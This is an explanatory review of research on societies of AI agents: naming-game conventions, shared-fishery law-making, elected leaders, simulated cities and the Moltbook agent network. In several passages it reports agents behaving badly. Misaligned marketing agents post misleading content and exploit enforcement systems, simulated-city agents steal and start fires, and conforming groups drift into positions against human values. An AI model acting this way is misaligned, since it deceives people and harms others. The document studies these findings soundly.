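Efficiency is also not the only thing that determines who controls what. Competition law can block a merger that would save money, and privacy law can stop organisations from pooling their records. Owners also have reasons to refuse a merger. Dai points out that an AI that lets a particular person correct it or shut it down apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't accept the same control. He sees this as a competitive weakness in AIs built to be safe. But as long as owners insist on that control, their agents will stay separate.

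Some tasks also require separate agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) proposes that governments use AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. The audit would be worthless if the two systems had merged. Separation also helps security, because an attacker who takes control of one agent controls only part of the whole.

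Competition between countries could weaken these barriers. If one country grew much faster by putting its whole economy under a single AGI, others might feel forced to follow, especially if they feared a war. The strength of that pressure would depend on whether central control is more efficient, which Hayek disputed.

Evans and colleagues also claim more broadly that intelligence is inherently social and that future gains will come from richer societies of humans and AIs. They point out that language, writing and bureaucracy each made groups more capable without improving any individual brain. But these advances happened among minds that couldn't copy or merge their contents, so they are weak evidence about minds that can. The octopus, which is intelligent but solitary, also counts against the idea that intelligence has to be social.

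### How far apart one mind's parts can be

Physics limits a single mind even if it has one owner and one goal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30,000 km in a tenth of a second. A mind that thinks *k* times faster than a human, and can tolerate a delay that feels like *t* seconds, must therefore keep its parts within

*d* = *ct*/*k*

of one another, where *c* is the speed of light. For a mind a million times faster than a human, a delay that feels like a tenth of a second allows only 30 m. A message from London to New York, about 5,600 km away, would seem to take more than five hours to arrive, and the reply would take five more.

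Sandberg (1999) concludes in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that, in general, a faster system must either be smaller or consist of modules that rarely need to communicate over long distances. Gravity limits size much less. Sandberg calculates that a solid ball of diamond would collapse under its own weight only if its radius exceeded about 9,760 km, somewhat larger than the Earth's.

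In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg works out how large a computer can be if all its parts have to stay synchronized. Its radius must be less than the distance light travels in half a processing step. A computer the size of the Earth could take about 25 steps a second, while one that takes a billion steps a second could have a radius of only 15 cm. Heat also limits size. A ball that produced as much heat per litre as a human brain, and lost it only by radiating from its surface, would melt if its radius were more than about 2 km. Pumping coolant through it would allow a larger ball, but the pipes would push its parts further apart.

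A very large mind could still exist. It could think slowly, or consist of many fast parts that occasionally consult one another, as Sandberg suggests. But fast parts would have to act on their own information while they waited for an answer, much as a ship's captain did before radio, so they could be separate decision-makers even if they shared a goal completely.

Today's agents are too slow for the speed of light to matter much. A model that writes 100 words a second spends 10 milliseconds on each word, and light travels 3,000 km in that time. These agents are divided now because each has its own context.

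### Voices inside one mind

A single mind might already contain a society. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that human intelligence arises from many simple parts, which he called agents, none of which has a mind of its own. *DialogueReason* (2025) applies the idea to language models, and suggests that when a model writes "Wait..." partway through its reasoning, this could be attributed to a "reflection agent".

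Several proponents of the claim that intelligence is social have looked for such voices in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted conversational behaviours in the working, such as asking a question and answering it, or disagreeing with an earlier idea. After adjusting for length, the share of problems where the working included a question and its answer was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model most closely related to it. The share with a change of perspective was 21 points higher.

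Gemini also estimated how many voices each piece of reasoning contained. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, it found five, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions. To test Gemini's accuracy, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and in debates between two people it attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker.

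Every debate in that test had at least two speakers, so the test shows that Gemini can tell speakers apart, but not that it can recognise one person thinking aloud. The definition of disagreement included phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", which people often say to themselves while checking a sum.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style improves the answers. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that occurs with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They then had the model work on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

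Strengthening the surprise pattern clearly helped, but it may not have done so by making the model more social, because it also made the model check its results much more often. When Kim and colleagues instead strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns, accuracy improved by only about 4 percentage points more than when they strengthened non-conversational ones.

Training experiments give better evidence that conversation itself helps. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. It began to question and contradict itself more. They also gave some models examples of several characters solving problems together, and others examples of a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen models reached about 38% accuracy with the dialogues and 28% with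 the monologues. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 40% with the dialogues and 18% with the monologues after 150 steps. Dialogue was evidently a useful format for these models, though they were tiny by current standards and the puzzles were simple.

Treating a voice in a model's written reasoning as a separate part of the model is also risky, because research reviewed in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) confirms that written reasoning is often an unreliable guide to what happens inside the model. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, are less cautious and write of a society debating "inside every reasoning model".

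### Parts and members

*AGIs as collectives* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, distinguishes parts of a mind from members of a group. A single AGI might consist of modules that developers trained together for one objective. Each member of a collective is intelligent on its own, can switch roles, and may have its own goals. Modules are more tightly integrated, which makes them efficient. Ngo expects a person with a brain twice the normal size to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But a collective can reorganise more easily, just as people can change how they hold meetings more easily than how their brains work.

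A commenter on Ngo's essay doubts that there is a sharp line between one large mind and a society of agents, and suggests imagining that someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. By this test, if both sides keep pursuing goals, there were two AIs before the cut. But the test shows what the parts could become, which may differ from what they were. Researchers still argue about how separate the two halves of a human brain become when surgeons cut the fibres between them, and even if the result is two minds, it doesn't follow that there were two before the operation.

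The three tests for a social structure instead concern how the parts work while they are connected. The voices in a model's reasoning fail the first test because they share one context. The sceptic in the chemistry problem can't have any information that the other four voices lack. The voices also usually disappear when the run ends.

Evans and colleagues describe agents that start new instances to handle parts of a task. This case is different because each instance can learn something the others haven't.

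| Parts | Does each have its own state? | Do their relations last? | Do the relations change what they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's simple agents | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Voices in one model's working | No | No | Probably |
| Instances started for a single task | Yes | Only if their roles continue | Yes |
| Copies that manage a company's departments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Patel's company therefore has a social structure, even though he describes it as close to the product of a single mind. The copy in charge of advertising knows things that the copy in charge of maps doesn't, and each has to take account of what the other is doing. They may not need contracts or courts, but they will need to agree on who decides what. The company could avoid this only by giving every copy all the others' knowledge as soon as they acquired it, which would be harder the further apart the copies were and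 the faster they thought.

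## Conventions, norms and institutions in experiments with AI agents

The copies that run Patel's imaginary company would have to agree on who decides what. Researchers have tested whether groups of AI agents can reach such agreements on their own, starting with games in which the agents only have to choose the same name. Other experiments gave agents a lake to share or a small world to live in. The designers always supply something, such as points, roles or a list of options, so the results have to be judged by what the agents added.

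### Agreeing on a name

The naming game models how a group could come to share a word without anyone choosing it for the group. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) sets out the classic rules. Every player starts without a word for a given object. At each step, one randomly chosen player says a word to another. A speaker who has no word invents one, and a speaker who has several picks one at random. If the listener doesn't know the word, she adds it to the words she knows. If she knows it, both players forget every other word they have.

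Suppose Ann tells Bob that the object is a "blip", and Bob adds the word to his empty list. Cat then tells him it is a "zot", so Bob has two words. When Ann says "blip" to Bob again, he recognises it and forgets "zot". Because each success removes rival words, a word that gets slightly ahead tends to become the one everyone uses. The number of conversations needed for everyone to agree grows roughly as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of players. A group four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many conversations, or twice as many per player.

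Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli adapted the game for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; results published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24, and each of the two chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but never mentioned a wider group. The order of the letters changed every time, so agents couldn't match just by picking the first one.

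With all four models in the study, the whole group came to use a single name. With three of them, this happened within 15 rounds of play. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Groups of agents settled on some names far more often than others, even when single agents had no clear preference. A Llama 3.1 agent choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in its first game, not clearly different from half. By the third game, M's share had risen to 56%, because agents reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Once M was slightly more common, agents succeeded with it more often and its lead grew. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, which can't be detected by testing one agent in its first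 game.

They also tested how easily a few stubborn agents could overturn an agreed name by always using the alternative. Earlier experiments on people suggested that a committed minority of about 25% is enough. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3, about one agent in a group of 48, to a majority of 67% for Llama 2. A smaller share was enough to overturn a less favoured name, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any stubborn agents.

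Ashery and colleagues supplied the list of names, the points and the memory, and told each agent to maximise its own score given what its partner did. They asked the model to predict a player's next move, as if watching the game from outside. But they didn't tell the agents which name to choose or ask the whole group to agree, so the choice and the agreement both came from the interactions.

In some naming games, agents agree without negotiating. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports five models whose agents matched in all of their first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. By chance, they would have matched about one time in ten. The agents could hardly have negotiated this before they had any experience of one another. They shared a habit, like the 18 Anthropic agents that gave their branches the same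 name.

Stubborn agents are a better test of whether the others are following a convention, because they change what some members do and show whether the rest follow. In one of the benchmark's runs, six stubborn agents in a group of 24 won over all the others within 162 interactions. Two models switched when 20% of the group was stubborn, five needed at least 30%, and for two others no share the researchers tried was enough. An agent that never switches may be following a habit, but it also scores more by keeping the old name if most of its partners still use it.

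Language models also depart from the classic rules in ways that could affect how names spread. In *Microscopic dynamics*, a model played the listener and answered yes or no to each word. Sometimes it rejected a word that was already on its list, which left both players' lists unchanged. At other times it accepted a word it had never seen and discarded all the words on its list, so a new word could replace an established one in a single conversation.

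Group size can decide the outcome too. In work that Anagnou and Salge describe, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that a group's preference for one word strengthens as the group grows. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement picks the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Lewis requires a convention to have an alternative that people would have kept to if nearly everyone had followed it. The finding complicates this requirement because, in some of these large groups, agents would keep using the other word if they all began with it, but they never arrive at it from the usual starting point.

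### Agreement without rewards

Agents can also converge when they gain nothing by it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) put up to 1,000 agents in a group and assigned each agent a meaningless opinion, "k" or "z", with half starting with each. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose again. The agents had no memory and received no points, and nobody told them to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier.

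Let *m* be the share of the group that supports k minus the share that supports z. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose k was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports k, so that *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses k half the time. If *β* is 1, it chooses k about 60% of the time, so on average the majority neither grows nor shrinks. If *β* is 3.75, a value that matches how quickly GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed, it chooses k 82% of the time and the majority grows fast.

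A growing majority doesn't guarantee full agreement, because agents occasionally pick the other option even when everyone else agrees. The formula puts the chance of this at about *e*^(−2*β*), which is 1.8% when *β* is 2. A group of 30 would then have about half a dissenter at a time on average, and could easily reach moments of complete agreement. A group of 1,000 would have about 18 dissenters and would almost never do so. Agreement is likely only if the expected number of dissenters, *N* × *e*^(−2*β*), is below one, which means that

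*β* > ½ ln *N*.

The pull towards the majority, *β*, must exceed a threshold that rises with group size and is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. With most models, *β* falls as the group grows.

The largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo estimate is less certain because it rests on a single run at the largest size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit is unknown because it was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to have higher limits. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, De Marzo and colleagues split them by opinion and ran the process again, and the groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

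De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people with whom humans can supposedly maintain relationships. The comparison is weak, because an agent that reads a list of letters has no relationships to maintain. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

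The agents pass the test of following what others do, since the formula describes exactly how their choices change with the group's. But they had no reason to agree, so this is conformity rather than the solution to a shared problem. The only record of the agreement was a list that the experimenters' program kept and showed to each agent. The prompt also called the other agents "all your friends", although changing the wording had little effect on the most advanced models.

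Conformity can lead a group to a bad position as easily as to a harmless one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes each agent as influenced by both its own leaning towards a position and the majority's position. Across nine models, groups of agents that each behaved well alone could get stuck in a position that conflicted with human values.

### Sharing a fishery

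Unlike picking a letter, following some norms requires restraint. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced an early test of this, GovSim, in which agents share a lake and decide each month how many tons of fish to catch. The remaining fish reproduce, but if the agents take too many, the stock collapses for good. Even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if it looks far enough ahead. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and most failed because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of their catch.

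Other early research used the donor game, in which one agent can give something up so that another gains more. The recipient can't repay the donor, but others may hear about the gift and be generous to the donor later. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Vallinder and Hughes (2025) as reproducing norms of cooperation among language-model agents.

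In these studies the experimenters set the rules, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) the agents could write their own. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round. An agent that caught fewer drew on its savings, and if those ran out, it dropped out permanently. After each catch, agents could propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and summarised its effects before the agents voted. A law that won a majority took effect automatically in every later round.

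The fish left after each catch doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. A lake that holds 100 fish can therefore supply 50 a round, more than the 35 that five agents need. In a harsher version, the capacity gradually fell to 65, which left barely enough fish over the whole game. In the harshest version, it fell to 56, which can supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

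| Fish supply | Agents can't make laws | Agents can make laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75% |
| Barely enough for five | 5% | 5% |
| Enough for four | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, nine more runs out of 40 succeeded with self-government, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

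The agents proposed laws that could have saved most of them. If one agent left, the other four could live on 28 fish, and removal by law didn't count as starvation. In the main runs, about 17% of proposals would have expelled an agent that the summary named, but only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. Agents were also much more willing to expel others than themselves. With Qwen 3.5 122B, an agent voted for its own proposal 85% of the time when it turned out to expel another agent and 3% when it turned out to expel the proposer.

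The way the software presented a law had a large effect on whether agents approved it. Rehm took a real law from one run, changed only the timing of the expulsion it would cause, and had agents vote on it again. They approved it 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the summary showed no victim. Immediate removal of one unnamed agent passed 15% of the time, so hiding the name alone had a much smaller effect. Two thirds of the agents voting on the delayed law mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so its higher approval was not simply due to agents overlooking what it did.

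Adding a single sentence could also reverse an agent's attitude to its own removal. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents accepted being expelled 34% of the time with no added sentence, 91% of the time after one about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about acting in their own interest. This gives some support to the objection that the agents have no real stakes, since their interests depend so heavily on one sentence.

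Rehm tried three remedies in the harshest version. Giving the group a treasury of 100 fish raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly by letting agents support one another without expelling anyone. Letting the agents reason at length before acting also raised it to 27.5%, but every success involved a smaller group. Allowing one agent to pass laws alone raised it to only 15%, which could have been chance. Agents who kept to a sustainable catch would have been at most seven fish short per round, so the treasury could have covered all 12 rounds, yet the groups that had it still failed in nearly three quarters of the runs.

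The agents decided the content of the laws, while Rehm supplied the majority vote, the preview and the list of things a law could change. The agents couldn't, for example, require a different kind of vote to expel someone.

### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a similar fishery. In the main version, eight agents fished for up to six cycles. Four were candidates, and the other four elected one of them at the start of each cycle. The winner's plan guided the group, but each agent still decided privately how much to catch.

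Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. Among GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, the results depended heavily on the leader.

| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Permanent leader who wanted to beat the others | 101 | 1.1 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
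| Permanent leader who wanted the group to do well | 221 | 5.8 |

The lake held at most 100 fish, so the group with the competitive leader typically emptied it in the first cycle. A permanent leader who put the group's interests first did better than elected leaders. But elections let voters avoid a bad leader, and they usually did. Competitive candidates often received no votes.

This is evidence that agents can choose sensibly among leaders, but not that they would create the office themselves. Faulkner and colleagues created the candidates, wrote their personalities, and held an election every cycle. They also let the leader see and report on everyone's catch. Groups without a leader had neither the report nor any agents with instructions to care about the group, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the election itself.

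### Punishing those who don't punish

Laws that run as programs are enforced automatically, but most norms need someone to punish people who break them, and the punisher has to give up resources to do it. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. Each round, it also chooses between a group that allows rewards and punishments and a group that doesn't. An agent that spends one token on punishment takes three from its target.

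Suppose a punished free rider starts contributing, which gains each of the other four members two tokens. The member who spent one token on the punishment gains only one overall, while the other three gain two. Each would therefore prefer someone else to do the punishing, and perhaps nobody will, which is a second free-rider problem.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution called a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when others break norms. As *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) explains, members punish both those who break the norm and those who fail to punish norm-breakers. If failing to punish costs three tokens and punishing costs one, each member does better to punish. But punishing the non-punishers also costs tokens, so the same problem can recur with that punishment. Another solution avoids this cost by relying on reputation, so that agents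 who behave well receive more help later.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that compete for rewards, such as marketing agents that may post misleading content to win attention. Misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an edge over competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Systems that tracked each agent's reliability over time and imposed harsher penalties for repeated misbehaviour worked better. Ye and Steinhardt designed the enforcement systems themselves, so their results don't show whether agents would create such systems on their own.

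### Coalitions and commands in TerraLingua

Some experiments give agents a place to live instead of a particular problem to solve. In 2023, researchers at Stanford put 25 agents in Smallville, a simulated town. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the agents made friends and, after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, chose their own dates and asked them out.

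*TerraLingua* (2026) started twenty agents on a 50-by-50 grid with scattered food. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps and died earlier if it ran out of energy. Agents could send messages, give or steal energy, produce offspring, and leave written notes for others. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps.

Agents formed coalitions by inviting one another to explore together, and divided work among themselves. One group wrote a guide assigning adventurous agents to explore unknown areas and anxious ones to take charge of safety. Some agents also tried to lead. Around step 2,600 of one run, one wrote a note ordering everyone to report to a certain square and warning that "non-compliance will be met with decisive action". Agents soon wrote other notes calling for independence and declaring such orders outdated, but a later note contained a threat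 to destroy unauthorised collaborations.

By then, at least 26 full lifetimes had passed, so none of the founders was alive. Notes could outlast their authors and shape what later agents did, which is a large part of what makes an institution. To test how much notes mattered, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write notes but not read any. These agents formed more groups, with looser ties, and had the least division of labour. Yet their populations lasted longest, about 2,250 steps on average compared with 1,670 in the main version. Shared writing apparently helped agents organise but not survive, perhaps because reading so many notes distracted them from finding food.

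Aggression and attempts at dominance were most common in the version where food was plentiful. Agents in that version also remembered 20 steps instead of one, so the result may not mean that scarcity encourages cooperation.

The leaders and followers found in *TerraLingua* depended considerably on how the experiment was designed. The researchers gave agents personality traits, including one for dominance, and an action for stealing energy. They also had another AI label the agents' behaviour from a prepared list that included coalitions and hierarchies, so it was looking for them. The researchers report that, on average, about 41% of the agents in a note's own group read it, compared with 6% of the agents outside that group. But exchanging notes was one of the criteria for placing agents in the same group, so part of the gap follows from how the researchers defined the groups.

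### Work and authority among simulated clans

Ji and colleagues tested an idea from the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who described rural society as circles of obligation that weaken with distance from the family. They simulated 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two clans of six, and the other six had no family. In each round, agents formed communities, discussed who should do which work, and then chose their own tasks. The program pooled each community's goods and divided them according to the members' preferences.

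Nobody appointed leaders, so Ji and colleagues measured authority by how often other agents adopted an agent's proposals for dividing the work. Some agents kept more authority than others throughout. The agents that made the most proposals had the most authority, while talking more or being richer had no clear effect. This kind of authority may be little more than setting the agenda, though authority in many human committees works the same way.

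Agents cooperated more with relatives than with members of the other clan. When all agents had the same skills, about 34% of proposals stayed within a clan and only 7% went to the other clan. When the clans had different skills, family mattered less for authority. This fits dependence theory, since an agent whose relatives all do the same job needs outsiders for all other work.

The designers set up the clans and the pooling of goods, and they also made each agent assess its feelings and moral judgements about the others before acting. When Ji and colleagues removed these assessments, specialisation remained as strong, with a score of about 0.98 out of 1 for DeepSeek-V3, but authority fell by 70% and proposals between clans nearly disappeared. The agents' lasting differences in authority therefore depended heavily on the psychology the designers gave them.

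Two problems make these results less secure. The specialisation score compares each agent's skills with its own preferences, so a high score doesn't prove that different agents do different jobs. Ji and colleagues also list figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini that are identical to three decimal places on several measures, which looks like a mistake and weakens their claim that the pattern holds across three models.

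### A company's simulated cities

The most dramatic results come from *Emergence World*, a demonstration by Emergence AI, a New York firm that sells AI agents to businesses. In May 2026, the firm ran five copies of a simulated city for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four cities each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026) gives these figures.

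| Model | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | The city lasted all 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents had died by day 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All agents had died within four days |
| Mixed | No figure given | Three agents survived |

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they neglected to keep up their energy, much like the agents in Downes and colleagues' pilot that took too little and ran out of reserves. The Claude agents made 58 proposals for governing their city and cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. With so little disagreement, it is hard to tell whether they were governing themselves or just being agreeable. Many agents also didn't vote, since there were only about six votes per proposal.

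Emergence AI supplied the agents' roles, a rule that proposals needed 70% support, and about 120 tools, some of which allowed agents to break the law. The agents decided what to propose and whether to steal or start fires. But because there was only one city per model, nobody can tell how much of the differences between cities came from the models and how much from chance. For example, one early theft might have led to others.

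The firm's researchers think behaviour spreads this way. Deepak Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads similarly. Claude agents had stayed honest among themselves but behaved differently in the mixed city. They may have been copying their neighbours, or they may have been defending themselves against theft, which they could do without copying anyone. Running the mixed city many times, with the first crime removed in half the runs, would help distinguish the two explanations.

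## What AI agents do on social networks of their own

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. The main question about it is also whether agents change because of their neighbours. It had far more members than any simulated city, and nobody ran it as an experiment. That makes its agents' behaviour more natural, but also makes it hard to tell what they did by themselves.

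### How Moltbook works

Moltbook looks much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, and comment and vote on one another's posts, while people are only supposed to read. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes how an agent typically takes part. Its owner runs it with an open-source program called OpenClaw and writes a file describing its personality. Moltbook supplies a second file with instructions for using the site and suggested subjects, such as "something you helped your human with today". The program wakes the agent at intervals of at least four hours. The agent reads some posts, decides whether to write anything, and stops until the next interval.

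Owners have more control than this routine suggests. They can rewrite the personality file or tell the agent to post about a given subject. In the first days, people could even bypass the agents. Ning Li reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that the news outlet 404 Media found people could use it to post as any agent. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. The breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January.

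Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). By then or soon after, most of the early participants had stopped posting. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, counted 38,830 authors up to 8 February. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted only 3,479 in the 15 days to 3 May, who still wrote 202,213 posts. The busiest tenth wrote 78% of them, and one account posted about every three and a half minutes.

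### Much talk, few conversations

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days from 28 January. A keyword search of the agents' posts and comments found about 100,000 mentions of governance, 99,000 of the economy and 20,000 of religion. The agents had founded some 50 religious communities. The best known, Crustafarianism, had only 51 subscribers. It had five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb and a theology that treated consciousness as a kind of moulting.

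These counts measure vocabulary. An agent that writes "we should hold a vote" adds to the total for governance even if nobody votes, and language models are trained on a lot of text about elections and churches. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents shared any beliefs or were reproducing patterns from their training.

They also found that only 4.1% of the 148,273 pairs of agents with any contact were reciprocal, meaning that each agent had replied to the other at least once. About 89% of comments responded directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no exchange went more than four levels deep. Ning Li found even less reciprocity, with 1.09% of links returned, and gives 20% to 30% as typical of human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a direct comparison with Reddit, also found substantially more reciprocal exchanges among people.

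The true reciprocity rate on Moltbook is probably somewhat higher than 4.1%, because the data are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues had 345,580 comments, while Li, Li and Zhou's data contain about 1.25 million for roughly the same days. A pair counts as reciprocal only if the data include a reply in each direction. If the true rate were 10% and the data included a random half of all links, the measured rate would be about 5%. Spam also lowers the rate. In Ning Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on one day, and few of the agents they commented on would have commented back. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for Moltbook's true rate to fall in the human range.

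### Whether agents change one another

Socialisation is lasting change in an individual's behaviour caused by interaction with other members of a group, so conversation alone isn't enough. Li, Li and Zhou use nearly the same definition, but add that the change must exceed any drift that would have happened anyway.

To measure change, the researchers used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. If an agent that usually wrote about gardening commented on a post about chess, they would compare the chess post with the agent's previous 20 or so posts and with its next 20. If the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the change would be 0.05. They repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on, to account for shifts in topic across the whole network. The changes for posts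 that agents had commented on centred on zero and were much like those for the random posts.

Votes seemed to have no effect either. Li, Li and Zhou looked at runs of ten posts by the same agent and checked whether its next ten were closer to the most popular of them than to the least popular. The results were about the same when they shuffled the votes at random. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research that found agents did shift towards the kind of content that won votes.

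The votes may not have been worth following, though. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent, and another included working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. An agent that ignored these votes might still respond to genuine ones.

The comparison of posts before and after a comment is limited because it measures the effect of a single comment, while the definition requires sustained interaction. It also includes only agents that wrote about 40 posts within 12 days, and agents that post this often may be unusually resistant to change.

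Studies covering longer periods have also found little adaptation. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts. Negative posts attracted many more replies than others, but most of the replies were neutral, and there was little sign of negativity spreading from one day to the next. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers 100 days of activity, attributes the differences in language between communities to the agents each community attracted, not to agents adapting after they joined.

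### A core without lasting leaders

Li, Li and Zhou also looked for leaders. They calculated every agent's daily PageRank, a score that is higher for agents that get replies from other high-scoring agents. A different handful of agents stood out each day. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments. Only one received valid recommendations, and those disagreed with one another.

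Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, seem at first to contradict this. They grouped 90,704 agents by their position in the network over about three weeks and found a clear core and periphery. Of these agents, 93.5% were barely active, 4.9% were active contributors, and fewer than 100 were major hubs.

To check how distinct these clusters were, Yee and Koh used the silhouette score. For each agent, let *a* be its average distance from the other members of its own cluster and *b* its average distance from the nearest other cluster. Its score is

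*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

which is close to 1 if the agent clearly belongs where it is. The average was 0.91, but Yee and Koh warn that the huge periphery inflates it. If the peripheral agents scored 0.95 simply because they all did almost nothing, and everyone else scored a mediocre 0.4, the average would still be 0.91. The score is therefore weak evidence that the active agents had distinct roles.

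A network can have a core even if the agents in it keep changing. Yee and Koh combined all three weeks into one network, which can't show whether the same agents stayed at the centre. Their evidence on influence is also unclear. In one analysis, agents became more likely to use a phrase after more exposure to it, though each additional exposure had less effect. In another, more exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Some of these phrases were only two words long, so agents could easily have used them independently.

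Few agents talked of a common identity. Cha and Kim looked for posts in which an agent spoke for AI agents as a group and also claimed, for example, that they face a shared threat or deserve certain rights. Only 26 of 227 agents wrote any such posts, and two of the 26 wrote 44% of them. These counts may be too high, since a second AI model confirmed only 19 of a sample of 50 posts.

Findings from Zhang and colleagues and from Li, Li and Zhou illustrate that Moltbook can look social at a single moment but show little social substance over time.

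| Feature | In a snapshot | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| Communities | Agents created 3,790 of them in nine days | 47% died within an hour of their creation |
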